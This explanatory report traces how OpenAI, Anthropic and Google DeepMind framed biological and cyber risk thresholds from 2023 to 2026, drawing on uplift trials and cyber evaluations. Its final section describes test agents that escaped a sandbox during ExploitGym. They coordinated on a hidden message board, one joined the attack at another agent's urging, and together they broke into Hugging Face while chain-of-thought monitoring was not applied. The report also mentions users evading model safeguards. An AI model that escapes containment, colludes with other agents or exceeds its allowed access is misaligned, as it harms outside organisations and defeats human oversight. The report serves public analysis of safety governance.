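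The trial ran for eight weeks from late June 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone received safety training and a four-hour introduction to language models, but no teaching in biology. They had to work out for themselves how to do five laboratory tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. One group had the internet, with AI tools blocked. The other also had the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

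The main outcome was success in all three of the tasks that formed the core sequence. Four of the 77 people with language models achieved it (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent), a difference small enough to be easily explained by chance. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40 per cent with the models and 19 per cent without, and the experts and forecasters they surveyed had expected 27 per cent with and 12 per cent without. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting even a moderate effect, such as a doubling of the odds of success.

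Hong and colleagues also compared the groups on each task. In growing cells, 69 per cent of the people with models succeeded, against 55 per cent of the others, and those with models finished about six days earlier. The gap in success rates fell just short of statistical significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. Across four of the tasks, the group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After seeing how few people had succeeded, the researchers chose to pool all five tasks in one statistical analysis. They estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that models make success less likely, to 2.62.

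Mid-2025 models therefore seem to have helped novices somewhat but left most of them well short of finishing. These models date from the start of the period Amodei's forecast covered. The result is evidence against a strong reading of the forecast, in which beginners could carry out the whole job by then, but it does not show what later models could do.

### How OpenAI reworded its thresholds

While these experiments were going on, OpenAI changed its definition of dangerous help with biology. The table compares the wording in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) with that in the updated *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025).

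| Level | December 2023, for all CBRN weapons | April 2025, for biological and chemical weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model is about as useful as textbooks and search engines | No such level |
| Medium | It helps existing experts create a known threat | No such level |
| High | It enables an expert to develop a new threat, or helps anyone with basic training in a relevant field create a threat | It helps a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, create a known threat, compared with unlimited use of the tools available in 2021 |
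| Critical | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or helps anyone at all create a known threat, or can complete the whole process with tools and equipment and no human | It enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can complete the whole process for a biological threat with tools and equipment and no human |

OpenAI dropped the case under High in which an expert develops a new threat that need not be highly dangerous. It did not move this case to Critical, which in 2023 already covered an expert developing a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI had included the weaker case as an early warning, reasoning that a weak new threat may come before a catastrophic one and may have no vaccine or other defence.

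A model might help trained virologists create a new agent of moderate danger but give advice that beginners can't follow. In 2023, such a model would have counted as High, and OpenAI could not have released it unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. Under the 2025 wording, it crosses neither threshold. The loss of the Medium level matters less, because OpenAI could release models at that level anyway, but OpenAI no longer had a level for recording that a model helped experts create known threats.

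The revision also removed the threshold based on a novice with no training. In 2023, a model that enabled anyone to create a known threat was rated Critical, and OpenAI was not to develop it further unless safeguards lowered the risk. In 2025, the same model would presumably be rated High, since it would also help people with a basic background, and development could continue under tighter security. The new rule is therefore more permissive about models that help people with no training, so the revision did not simply shift concern from experts to novices.

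The fixed baseline is an improvement because testers who compare each new model with whatever is already available, including last year's chatbots, may never see a large step. Suppose that 10 in 100 novices succeed with the tools of 2021, and that each of three successive models raises the number by 30 per cent, to 13, then 17, then 22. No single model adds much, but together they more than double the success rate, which a comparison with 2021 would show. Hong and colleagues showed that such a baseline is possible by blocking AI tools for their control group, including the summaries in search results.

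OpenAI's two remaining levels are High, for capabilities that significantly increase existing dangers, and Critical, for those that create a new kind of danger. Putting a known weapon in the hands of more people falls under High, and creating a powerful new weapon falls under Critical. A new but weak threat has no obvious place in this scheme. The revision clarified how to measure help for novices and narrowed the range of people whose progress could trigger the High safeguards.

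OpenAI's public statements are consistent with a deliberate choice of priorities. In June 2025 its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of its o3 model to reach High, and Fortune (2025) described the concern as chiefly about people with little or no scientific expertise. Futurism quoted Heidecke as being "more worried about replicating things that experts already are very familiar with" than about entirely new threats. That is a reason to put known threats first, but it doesn't explain why a trained person who uses a model to replicate one should be a lower priority than a beginner.

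### The case for biology and the case for novices

Anthropic's first reason for focusing on biology is severity. A virus can spread far beyond the people an attacker infects, whereas most other weapons do their damage in one place. Anthropic adds that some material obstacles are shrinking, because genetic material has become cheaper to make and standard kits and equipment are easier to get. If materials are no longer the bottleneck, the knowledge a language model supplies matters more. OpenAI argues that it is unacceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

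These are good reasons to test biology early, but they do not by themselves justify focusing on novices. The reason to focus on novices is that there are many of them, so AI could greatly enlarge the pool of possible attackers by helping them.

The strength of this argument depends on how much a model helps each group. In an invented example, ten trained people want to carry out an attack, each with a 1 in 10 chance of success, and so do 1,000 novices, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 from the trained group and 0.1 from the novices. If a model doubles everyone's chances, it adds 1 expected successful attack from the trained group and 0.1 from the novices. The novices' chances would have to become 11 times as high to add 1 as well. Novices would matter more with other figures, and nobody knows the true ones. But large numbers alone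 don't make novices the main danger, and comparing the two groups requires measuring both.

The most common objection to the novice threat model is that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that are hard to put into words, such as noticing that something has begun to go wrong. A beginner might therefore fail even if a chatbot supplied every instruction. The historical record is at least consistent with this. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon, with a median death toll of zero. The difficulty of the work may have kept people from trying, or few may have wanted to, and a chatbot can change only the difficulty.

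In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject the objection about tacit knowledge and warn that safety assessments based on it can create a false sense of security. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and argue that language models can put into words what makes such projects succeed. One bomb-maker is weak evidence about biology, which involves work with living material, but his case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical chemistry. It is therefore unsafe to assume that tacit knowledge will always be a barrier.

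The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues provides evidence for both sides. More than half of the participants with only the internet managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be hard to learn without a teacher. In the genetic engineering task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which were failures of information that better models could reduce. On the other hand, both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model. A video can show what healthy cells look like and how to handle them, which text conveys poorly. Over the eight weeks, the participants with models also became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without them became more convinced that models would have helped.

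The way people used the models may explain some of the shortfall. For example, two in five participants with access to the models never uploaded a picture. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more time with a chatbot does not seem to help. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may need more prompting skill than a short course provides, or may lack the background to judge the models' answers.

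### Where trained users fit

If the second possibility is right, trained people would gain more from the same model, because they know which question to ask and can discard a bad answer. Hong and colleagues suggest this as one reason their results differ so much from reports of AI speeding up professional scientists' work. The larger gain OpenAI found for experts in 2024 is consistent with this, though the test had faults. Neither result proves that trained users are the greater danger, since they may already know much of what the model offers, and they have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice. Still, a test that leaves them out cannot show whether the first dangerous increase in ability will come from them.

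In July 2026 a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights published *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty et al., 2026), a method for running these trials that makes the non-expert part of the definition of uplift. The paper describes the use of non-experts as one of the requirements that developers' safety frameworks largely share. For biology, the team recruited people who had passed at least one relevant college course but had not finished a degree in the field. They excluded people with no skill as well as those with medium or high skill, and explained why. One group wrote attack plans with the model from the start, and another wrote plans without it and then revised them with its help. This let the team separate help in creating a plan from help in improving one.

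This makes results easier to compare, as the team intended. It also shows how path dependence can work. Developers define a threshold by what a novice can do, and testers recruit novices to find out whether a model has crossed it, so the resulting data are about novices. A developer that wanted a threshold for skilled users would have less data to base it on.

Surprisingly, Gupta and colleagues confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model sometimes gave instructions that experts rated as equal to their own. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had moved nuclear and radiological threats out of its Tracked Categories and into a list of areas for further research, where they had no High or Critical threshold of their own. The finding doesn't prove OpenAI wrong, because the Amazon team set its scenarios at 100 or more casualties, while OpenAI reserves its framework for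 harms such as thousands of deaths, and written plans for one model may reveal little about another. But the weapon with the worst possible outcome isn't necessarily the one for which a novice gets the most help.

Anthropic has begun to test skilled people, running written trials with PhD biologists for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Those with the model did better than those with only the internet. These trials weaken any claim that the whole field kept its focus on novices. They also show, as OpenAI's recruitment of 50 experts did in 2024, that testing skilled people was feasible. The choice of biology is a poor example of anchoring, because developers gave reasons for it that still hold. The treatment of skilled users is a better example, particularly at OpenAI. In 2025 it removed experts from the threshold that governs release, after its own first trial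 had given it reason to look more closely at them.

In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models. According to The Straits Times' *How runaway AI agents could pose an existential threat to humanity*, researchers had used Claude for questionable experiments on dangerous viruses, and some had tried to evade the safeguards or obscure the purpose of their work. These cases do not establish that anyone was making a weapon, or how common such use is. A risky experiment may have a scientific aim, and people sometimes hide legitimate work from a filter that keeps refusing it. But the cases do add evidence about how skilled users really behave, where earlier evidence had come mostly from volunteers playing a part. Skilled users are also harder for safeguards to judge than beginners, because a virologist may ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous in the course of ordinary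 research, while a beginner has few innocent reasons to ask.

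## Cyber thresholds from 2023 and the models that crossed them

Novices, the main focus of the biological tests, barely appear in OpenAI's early thresholds for cyberattacks. The cybersecurity section of its December 2023 framework is mostly about models that speed up professional attackers or attack computers without human help. OpenAI briefly noted that a model could also speed up less skilled groups that rely on phishing and purchased tools, and that people of many skill levels could use a valuable attack tool once a model had produced it. In 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity and the first it judged Critical, so the early wording can now be compared with real models.

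### Four levels, with discovery left out of the lowest

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a technique that uses it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. A system is hardened when its owners have taken extra measures to protect it. The table paraphrases the levels OpenAI published in December 2023 and their April 2025 replacements.

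| Level | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The model helps only with tasks other than programming, such as translation, and cannot carry out parts of an attack | No such level |
| Medium | It makes attackers much more productive at key tasks, for example by more than halving the time they need | No such level |
| High | It finds high-value exploits against hardened targets and shows that they work, without human help, or carries out such an operation from start to finish when given a detailed strategy | It removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in real operations |
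| Critical | It finds zero-days of every severity in all software projects and builds working exploits, without human help, or devises and carries out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal | The same, with "many hardened real-world critical systems" in place of all software projects |

OpenAI deliberately allowed a model that was good at finding vulnerabilities to count as Low, because it believed the harm comes from building an exploit and using it against a target. Under High, it added that the weaker kinds of vulnerability detection were already cheap on exploit markets, so a model that supplied them would not remove a bottleneck.

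This argument was sensible for a single flaw, because someone who learns of a flaw still has to turn it into an attack, which OpenAI described as a scarce skill that people generally learn from experience. Defenders also look for flaws so they can repair them. But the argument weakens if a model can find flaws faster than people can repair them, or if the model that finds a flaw can also write the exploit. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* names automated vulnerability discovery as one way AI could increase the impact of cyberattacks.

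The exclusion had little direct effect on releases, since OpenAI could release models at both Low and Medium. The gap between Medium and High was more serious. A model that could break into thousands of poorly defended organisations on its own, by finding and exploiting ordinary flaws, would not have counted as High under the 2023 wording, because the exploits would not be high-value and the targets would not be hardened. OpenAI could therefore have released it without further safeguards.

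The four cybersecurity tests that OpenAI gave as illustrations in its 2023 framework also leaned towards testing people who had a model's help. In one, security professionals looked for bugs in badly configured web servers, with and without GPT. This measured discovery, even though OpenAI had set discovery aside. In another, contestants in a hacking challenge used a version of ChatGPT that could run commands. The other two gave the model multiple-choice questions and deliberately obscured code to decipher. None of the four tested whether a model could carry out an attack by itself, which was what the upper levels described. OpenAI did propose a test of that kind under a different category, model autonomy, which would check whether a model could break through the defences around its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model).

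OpenAI's Preparedness Framework considered the possibility that the model itself could be an attacker. Before OpenAI continued with a model rated Critical, the framework required dependable evidence that the model would not start dangerous tasks unless explicitly told to. But tests of people assisted by a model were easier to run, and in 2023 few models could have got far in attacking a realistic network.

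### What the revision changed

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It also widened High to include targets that were only "reasonably hardened" and vulnerabilities that mattered in real operations without being high-value. In 2023 OpenAI had justified the threshold by stressing that the best exploits were scarce, but its main concern was now the volume of attacks, since a model that automated existing kinds of attack could upset the balance between attackers and defenders without inventing anything. By this standard, a model that breaks into thousands of poorly defended organisations would probably count as High.

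The change to Critical fixed a different problem, which was that nobody could show that a model can exploit all software. A single project that resisted the model would keep it below the threshold. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz had complained in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 that the Critical thresholds in general seemed too high. The new wording lowered the threshold to one that testers could plausibly check, although OpenAI didn't say how many systems count as "many".

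When OpenAI revised the Critical threshold, it kept the old threshold's rationale, that exploits "for all software" could lead to catastrophe. This is a small example of how wording persists when people revise a document piece by piece. It had no practical consequence because OpenAI uses the threshold itself to decide how to treat a model.

The timing is evidence against anchoring, because OpenAI did not wait for a model to expose the weaknesses in the old wording. It made these changes ten months before it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, when it believed that its most advanced models could not yet pose severe cyber risks even without safeguards.

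### The first model treated as High

Scores had begun to rise quickly in the second half of 2025. In a common test, the capture-the-flag challenge, a contestant breaks into a specially prepared system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on one such exercise in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 per cent in November. OpenAI judged the November model to be below High and reached the same conclusion about GPT-5.2-Codex in December. But that month it also announced that it was planning as though each new model could reach High. In January, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next releases in the Codex line of programming models would reach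 that level.

The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, released on 5 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company studied past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause large-scale damage or avoid detection. It then chose a test for each skill.

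OpenAI tested the ability to find and use exploits with professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, on which GPT-5.3-Codex did no better than GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI tested consistency with CVE-Bench, a public set of real web application vulnerabilities. The model had to find and exploit these from outside, without a description of the flaw or access to the source code. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 90 per cent of attempts, compared with 87 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI ran 34 of the challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts.

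The third test, Cyber Range, produced the clear improvement. It places a model in a simulated network and gives it an attacker's objective that it can reach only by combining several weaknesses. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of the 15 scenarios and GPT-5.2-Codex completed 8. A model passes a scenario if it succeeds in at least one of 16 tries, so GPT-5.3-Codex's 80 per cent score doesn't measure how reliably it succeeds. OpenAI also noted that the simulated networks had no defenders to notice and interrupt an attack, and fewer distractions than a real network.

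Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, got more ambiguous results. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 86 per cent of its attempts at simulated network attacks, up from 68 per cent for GPT-5.2-Codex, but was slightly worse at researching vulnerabilities and about the same at evading detection. It solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan a multi-stage attack and recover when something goes wrong.

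OpenAI conceded that it had no definitive evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex met the High threshold. It applied the safeguards because the model had passed all three of OpenAI's internal tests and the company could no longer rule out that it met the threshold. Anthropic had reasoned the same way about Claude Opus 4 and biology. The precaution would have been harder to justify under the 2023 wording, because that wording required success against hardened targets and OpenAI admitted that the Cyber Range scenarios did not represent any.

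By then OpenAI had also described in detail the attackers it was worried about. It distinguished sustained campaigns for espionage, coercion or disruption from everyday abuse such as phishing and opportunistic ransomware, and built its cyber safeguards around the campaigns. The attackers who run such campaigns are not novices, and neither was the Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic said in November 2025 had used Claude to run much of an espionage campaign.

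### Mythos Preview in the British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has tracked the cyber capabilities of advanced models since 2023 with progressively harder tests. Its results are a useful check on OpenAI's because AISI has no product to sell and tests several companies' models. In April 2026 it evaluated Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected industry partners because of its cyber capabilities. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up when performance was already improving rapidly.

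According to a summary of *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026), Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of attempts at expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI also ran a simulation called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

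Capture-the-flag tasks test a single technical skill, while the simulation tests whether a model can sustain an attack from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. A model must also be reliable at every step of a long attack. If the 32 steps were independent, it would need a success rate of about 96 per cent at each one to finish 3 times in 10. In practice a model can retry a step, so this figure is only a rough guide.

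Other results suggest that Mythos Preview was not an outlier. ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports an AISI comparison in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 71.4 per cent of expert tasks and Mythos Preview passed 68.6 per cent. Mythos Preview's score is a few points below the 73 per cent in the earlier summary, so small differences between models on this test deserve little weight. GPT-5.5 also became the second model to complete one of AISI's attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

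In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. According to the results quoted by Shah (2026) in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, it finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower, a second simulation that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts per version, the rise from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be chance. The first completion of Cooling Tower is better evidence of progress.

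In November 2025, AISI estimated that AI cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened this to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, though it was unclear whether they marked a new trend or a single jump. AISI revised its estimate promptly and still underestimated the pace, so a lag behind events is not by itself a sign of anchoring.

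### Astra and the Critical threshold

In one worked example in the 2023 framework, OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical in cybersecurity within six months, uses a fast-track procedure and holds back further training until safeguards are ready. The real sequence, at least in public, was shorter. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI announced that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls. Twenty-five days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it designated the model Critical.

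The evidence came from automated tests and experts. In ExploitBench, a model receives a description of a known vulnerability in a widely used browser component, along with the fix, and tries to build an exploit. Astra scored 100 per cent on 41 vulnerabilities. The score counts the best of five attempts, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that it may be inflated because Astra's training data could have included old vulnerabilities. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the vulnerability it was given, then recalled a different one and exploited that instead.

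OpenAI therefore built a second version from 20 serious vulnerabilities that had become public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and discovered and used two zero-days during the test. In expert-led assessments, it found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks. Astra could not have achieved these results by recalling old vulnerabilities, so they are much stronger evidence than the perfect score.

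Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* supports the finding of a sharp increase but also shows its limits. GPT-5.3-Codex had solved nothing on CyScenarioBench in February, while GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 27 per cent and Astra 59 per cent. In a separate test on real software and hardware with no planted flaws, Astra found and exploited several zero-days. It left most of the medium and hard challenges unsolved, however, and solved none in the most difficult group.

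Under the 2023 wording, Astra would not have met the first condition for Critical, because a model that fails most of Irregular's medium and hard challenges cannot exploit all software projects. It might have met the second condition, which OpenAI had left unchanged, by carrying out a new kind of attack from only a broad goal. But most of the published evidence is about finding and exploiting flaws. The 2025 revision therefore probably decided whether Astra reached Critical, or at least made that much easier to decide.

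The 2023 text did describe the right danger. A model that finds zero-days in well-protected systems and turns them into attacks without human guidance is close to OpenAI's description of Astra almost three years later. But the text set the threshold too high by requiring total success. A model can be extremely dangerous even if much software resists it, and harm can begin at lower capability levels. Fortune (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, was involved in the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

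OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and gave only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cyber capabilities. By then it had retired CVE-Bench and its internal capture-the-flag challenges, which it had used to assess whether models reached the High level, because recent models scored too well for the tests to tell them apart. CVE-Bench had helped to decide a model's level only seven months earlier. OpenAI had also added or replaced cyber tests several times during 2025, so institutional inertia describes its cyber testing poorly.

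### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other developers set different thresholds. Anthropic's first scaling policy, from September 2023, used biological weapons as its main example of misuse. The October 2024 revision set formal capability thresholds for CBRN weapons and AI research, but listed cyber operations among the capabilities that needed further investigation. Anthropic's decision to restrict Mythos Preview in 2026 shows that a company can respond to a danger for which its early policies set no formal threshold. But such a decision is harder for outsiders to predict and easier for the company to reverse.

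Google DeepMind included two cyber thresholds in the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024. One applied the novice threat model to cyberattacks, covering models that could enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks. In February 2025 Google DeepMind replaced it with a threshold for models that could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more, which applies to skilled attackers as well.

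The other threshold was for a model that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with limited security. OpenAI's High level did not cover such a model at the time. A workable alternative to OpenAI's wording was therefore published 11 months before OpenAI widened its own threshold, and 21 months before OpenAI first had a model it thought might cross that threshold.

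## Harm done by AI agents during testing

Developers test whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, usually well before release. In July 2026, it emerged that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environment during such testing and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered real organisations' systems during tests. Since 2023, developers had tied most of their safety requirements to the later point when a model reaches customers.

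### Release as the main gate

OpenAI's December 2023 framework allowed it to keep developing a model that was too risky to release, unless the risk was Critical. This rule suits a threat model in which a person misuses a chatbot, because that person can't misuse the model until it is available. It is less suited to autonomous agents, which can do harm even during testing if they have tools and can find a way out of the test environment.

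In its statement for the 2023 UK AI Safety Summit, OpenAI said its coming framework would add to safety work it already did "both before and after deployment". In the April 2025 version, OpenAI required security controls on High models during development and extended the framework to significant agents used only inside the company. But a research model that nobody planned to deploy came under the framework only if OpenAI forecast that it could pose a severe risk during development. The Safety Advisory Group decided unclear cases. The model that later led the break-in at Hugging Face was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release.

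Capability tests also create a danger. To estimate what a determined attacker could get out of a model, OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses and gives it the best supporting software available. This is sensible if the attacker is an outsider who may get around the refusals. But if the model is the attacker, it has more capability and fewer restraints during the test than at any other time.

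OpenAI requires safeguards during development for models that have reached its Critical capability level and for models it forecasts will reach it. If it fails to forecast that a model will reach Critical, it has to test the model to find out, and it runs those tests under the weaker rules for models below that level.

### What happened to model autonomy

The Alignment Research Center ran the first tests for autonomous behaviour, which GPT-4 failed before its release in March 2023. That December, OpenAI made model autonomy one of its four Tracked Categories, so a model's ability to act dangerously on its own could block its release. In April 2025, OpenAI split the category into three and kept only one as a Tracked Category.

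| Ability | Status from April 2025 | OpenAI's planned response |
|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement: speeding up AI research, including research that improves the model itself | Tracked Category | Stronger security at High; a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Long-range autonomy: carrying out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Research Category | A report on safeguards against the model itself, if it is High or Critical in a Tracked Category |
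| Autonomous replication and adaptation: surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and acquiring resources | Research Category | Conversion to a Tracked Category |

A model reaches High in self-improvement if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very capable mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. This threshold measures the speed of research and has little to do with whether an agent will stay in the environment its developers put it in.

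OpenAI said its threat models for the other two abilities were not yet mature enough for a Tracked Category, though they might qualify later. One of its five criteria for tracking a risk was that testers could measure it. That was an honest reason, but an ability that is hard to measure isn't less dangerous. In the same document, OpenAI described AI systems as "increasingly agentic" and expected that they would soon be able to create a meaningful risk of severe harm.

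Another criterion was severity, and the break-in at Hugging Face fell far short of the thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that OpenAI had in mind. A framework can therefore work as intended for catastrophes but do little about smaller incidents that reveal the same ability.

Anthropic also emphasized AI research, and had set a formal threshold for it in October 2024. AI companies probably find research ability easier to define and test than other kinds of autonomy, because they can compare a model's work with that of their own researchers.

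### A warning and a disputed clause

A sandbox is an isolated computer in which a model can act without affecting anything outside it. In the cybersecurity part of its 2025 framework, OpenAI had warned that models able to get past sandboxes or monitoring could, if they also had long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to "track and mitigate all other risks".

In a separate column next to the warning, OpenAI listed the safeguards it would require for a model at High. One safeguard, required before any "large-scale internal deployment", was protection against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions. OpenAI did not make this requirement conditional on autonomy.

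The difference mattered in February 2026, once OpenAI was treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity. Safety experts claimed that OpenAI had not put the required misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that it needed them only for a model that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*).

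OpenAI's reading is defensible, because the safeguard exists to address the risk listed beside it and that risk includes the condition. But in the framework, OpenAI had listed a model's inability to carry out tasks autonomously among the claims it might make in a safeguards report to show that a misaligned model is safe to deploy. That suggests OpenAI was supposed to demonstrate a lack of autonomy as part of the safeguards process, not use it as a reason to skip the process. The condition also depended on an ability for which OpenAI had set no threshold, because it had decided ten months earlier that the threat model was not mature enough.

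Even the critics' reading might not have covered what happened in July, because they were arguing about large-scale internal deployment and a capability test is not obviously a deployment.

### The break-ins of July 2026

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can find and exploit vulnerabilities. In its first public account, OpenAI (2026) described the test environment as "highly isolated". The agents could install software through an internal service, but OpenAI intended them to have no internet access. It had left out the safeguards it uses for released models to measure the full extent of the models' abilities.

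The agents got past these restrictions. They communicated on an improvised message board, shared discoveries and divided up work, although OpenAI had set them separate tasks. Between 10 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face while looking for a way to pass the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to the research model, which was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol agents also took part. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put the number of agents in the hundreds. By 19 July agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research systems.

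No person had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks, and these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck seldom gave up and sometimes tried riskier approaches instead. Some recognised that the attack was outside their task and refused to join it. One had similar doubts but went ahead when another agent told it to. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, so the break-in did not improve their scores. They wrongly believed that the test would also check how they had found the answer.

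OpenAI found a possible cause in the research model's training. During one training run, agents increasingly probed the limits of their environment, and some received rewards after doing so. This may have taught the model some of the behaviour that the sandbox was meant to contain.

OpenAI already had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag dangerous behaviour. These monitors covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not the ExploitGym tests. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that OpenAI had considered training and internal use the highest-risk work. The company had therefore recognised that models could be dangerous before release, but mistakenly treated testing as a safer activity.

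OpenAI calculates that its monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. But this calculation is for the system it was using in late August, after revising and expanding its monitoring. The system it had in early July might have done less well.

People at OpenAI also had warnings that did not depend on these monitors. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. Axios reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and that staff traced it to agents using the board but decided not to stop the test. In early July the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service, which happened to erase the message board, and resumed testing. By 8 July the agents had made another board. The leaders who dealt with the outage did not know about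 the board or understand how much the agents were communicating. OpenAI has since conceded that it should have responded faster to some of the early signals.

The research groups METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The published account of the missed warnings in May and June therefore comes mainly from OpenAI.

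Anthropic's incidents seem to have had a simpler cause. The company said in July that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. "Misconfigured" suggests that people had set up the tests wrongly, rather than that the models had defeated working safeguards. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during pre-release testing, so the problem was not confined to one company's procedures.

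Some experts thought the models behind the Hugging Face incident had reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI asked whether the company disputed this, and OpenAI did not answer when Nolan asked the same question. The framework left room for argument because one of the two ways to reach Critical is to exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels", and it was unclear whether those used at Hugging Face were varied or serious enough. External rules for unreleased models may also be uncertain. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that European reporting rules may not apply to the model that did most of the damage.

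### New safeguards and an old framework

OpenAI applied its rule about development to Astra, citing the framework when it slowed work on the model in August, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI therefore used its pre-release check in practice, at least when a model appeared dangerous enough.

On 18 August OpenAI announced wider changes. It had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive a top-priority alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimated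 that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it covers, which gives some idea of how much computing it had avoided using by leaving tests unmonitored.

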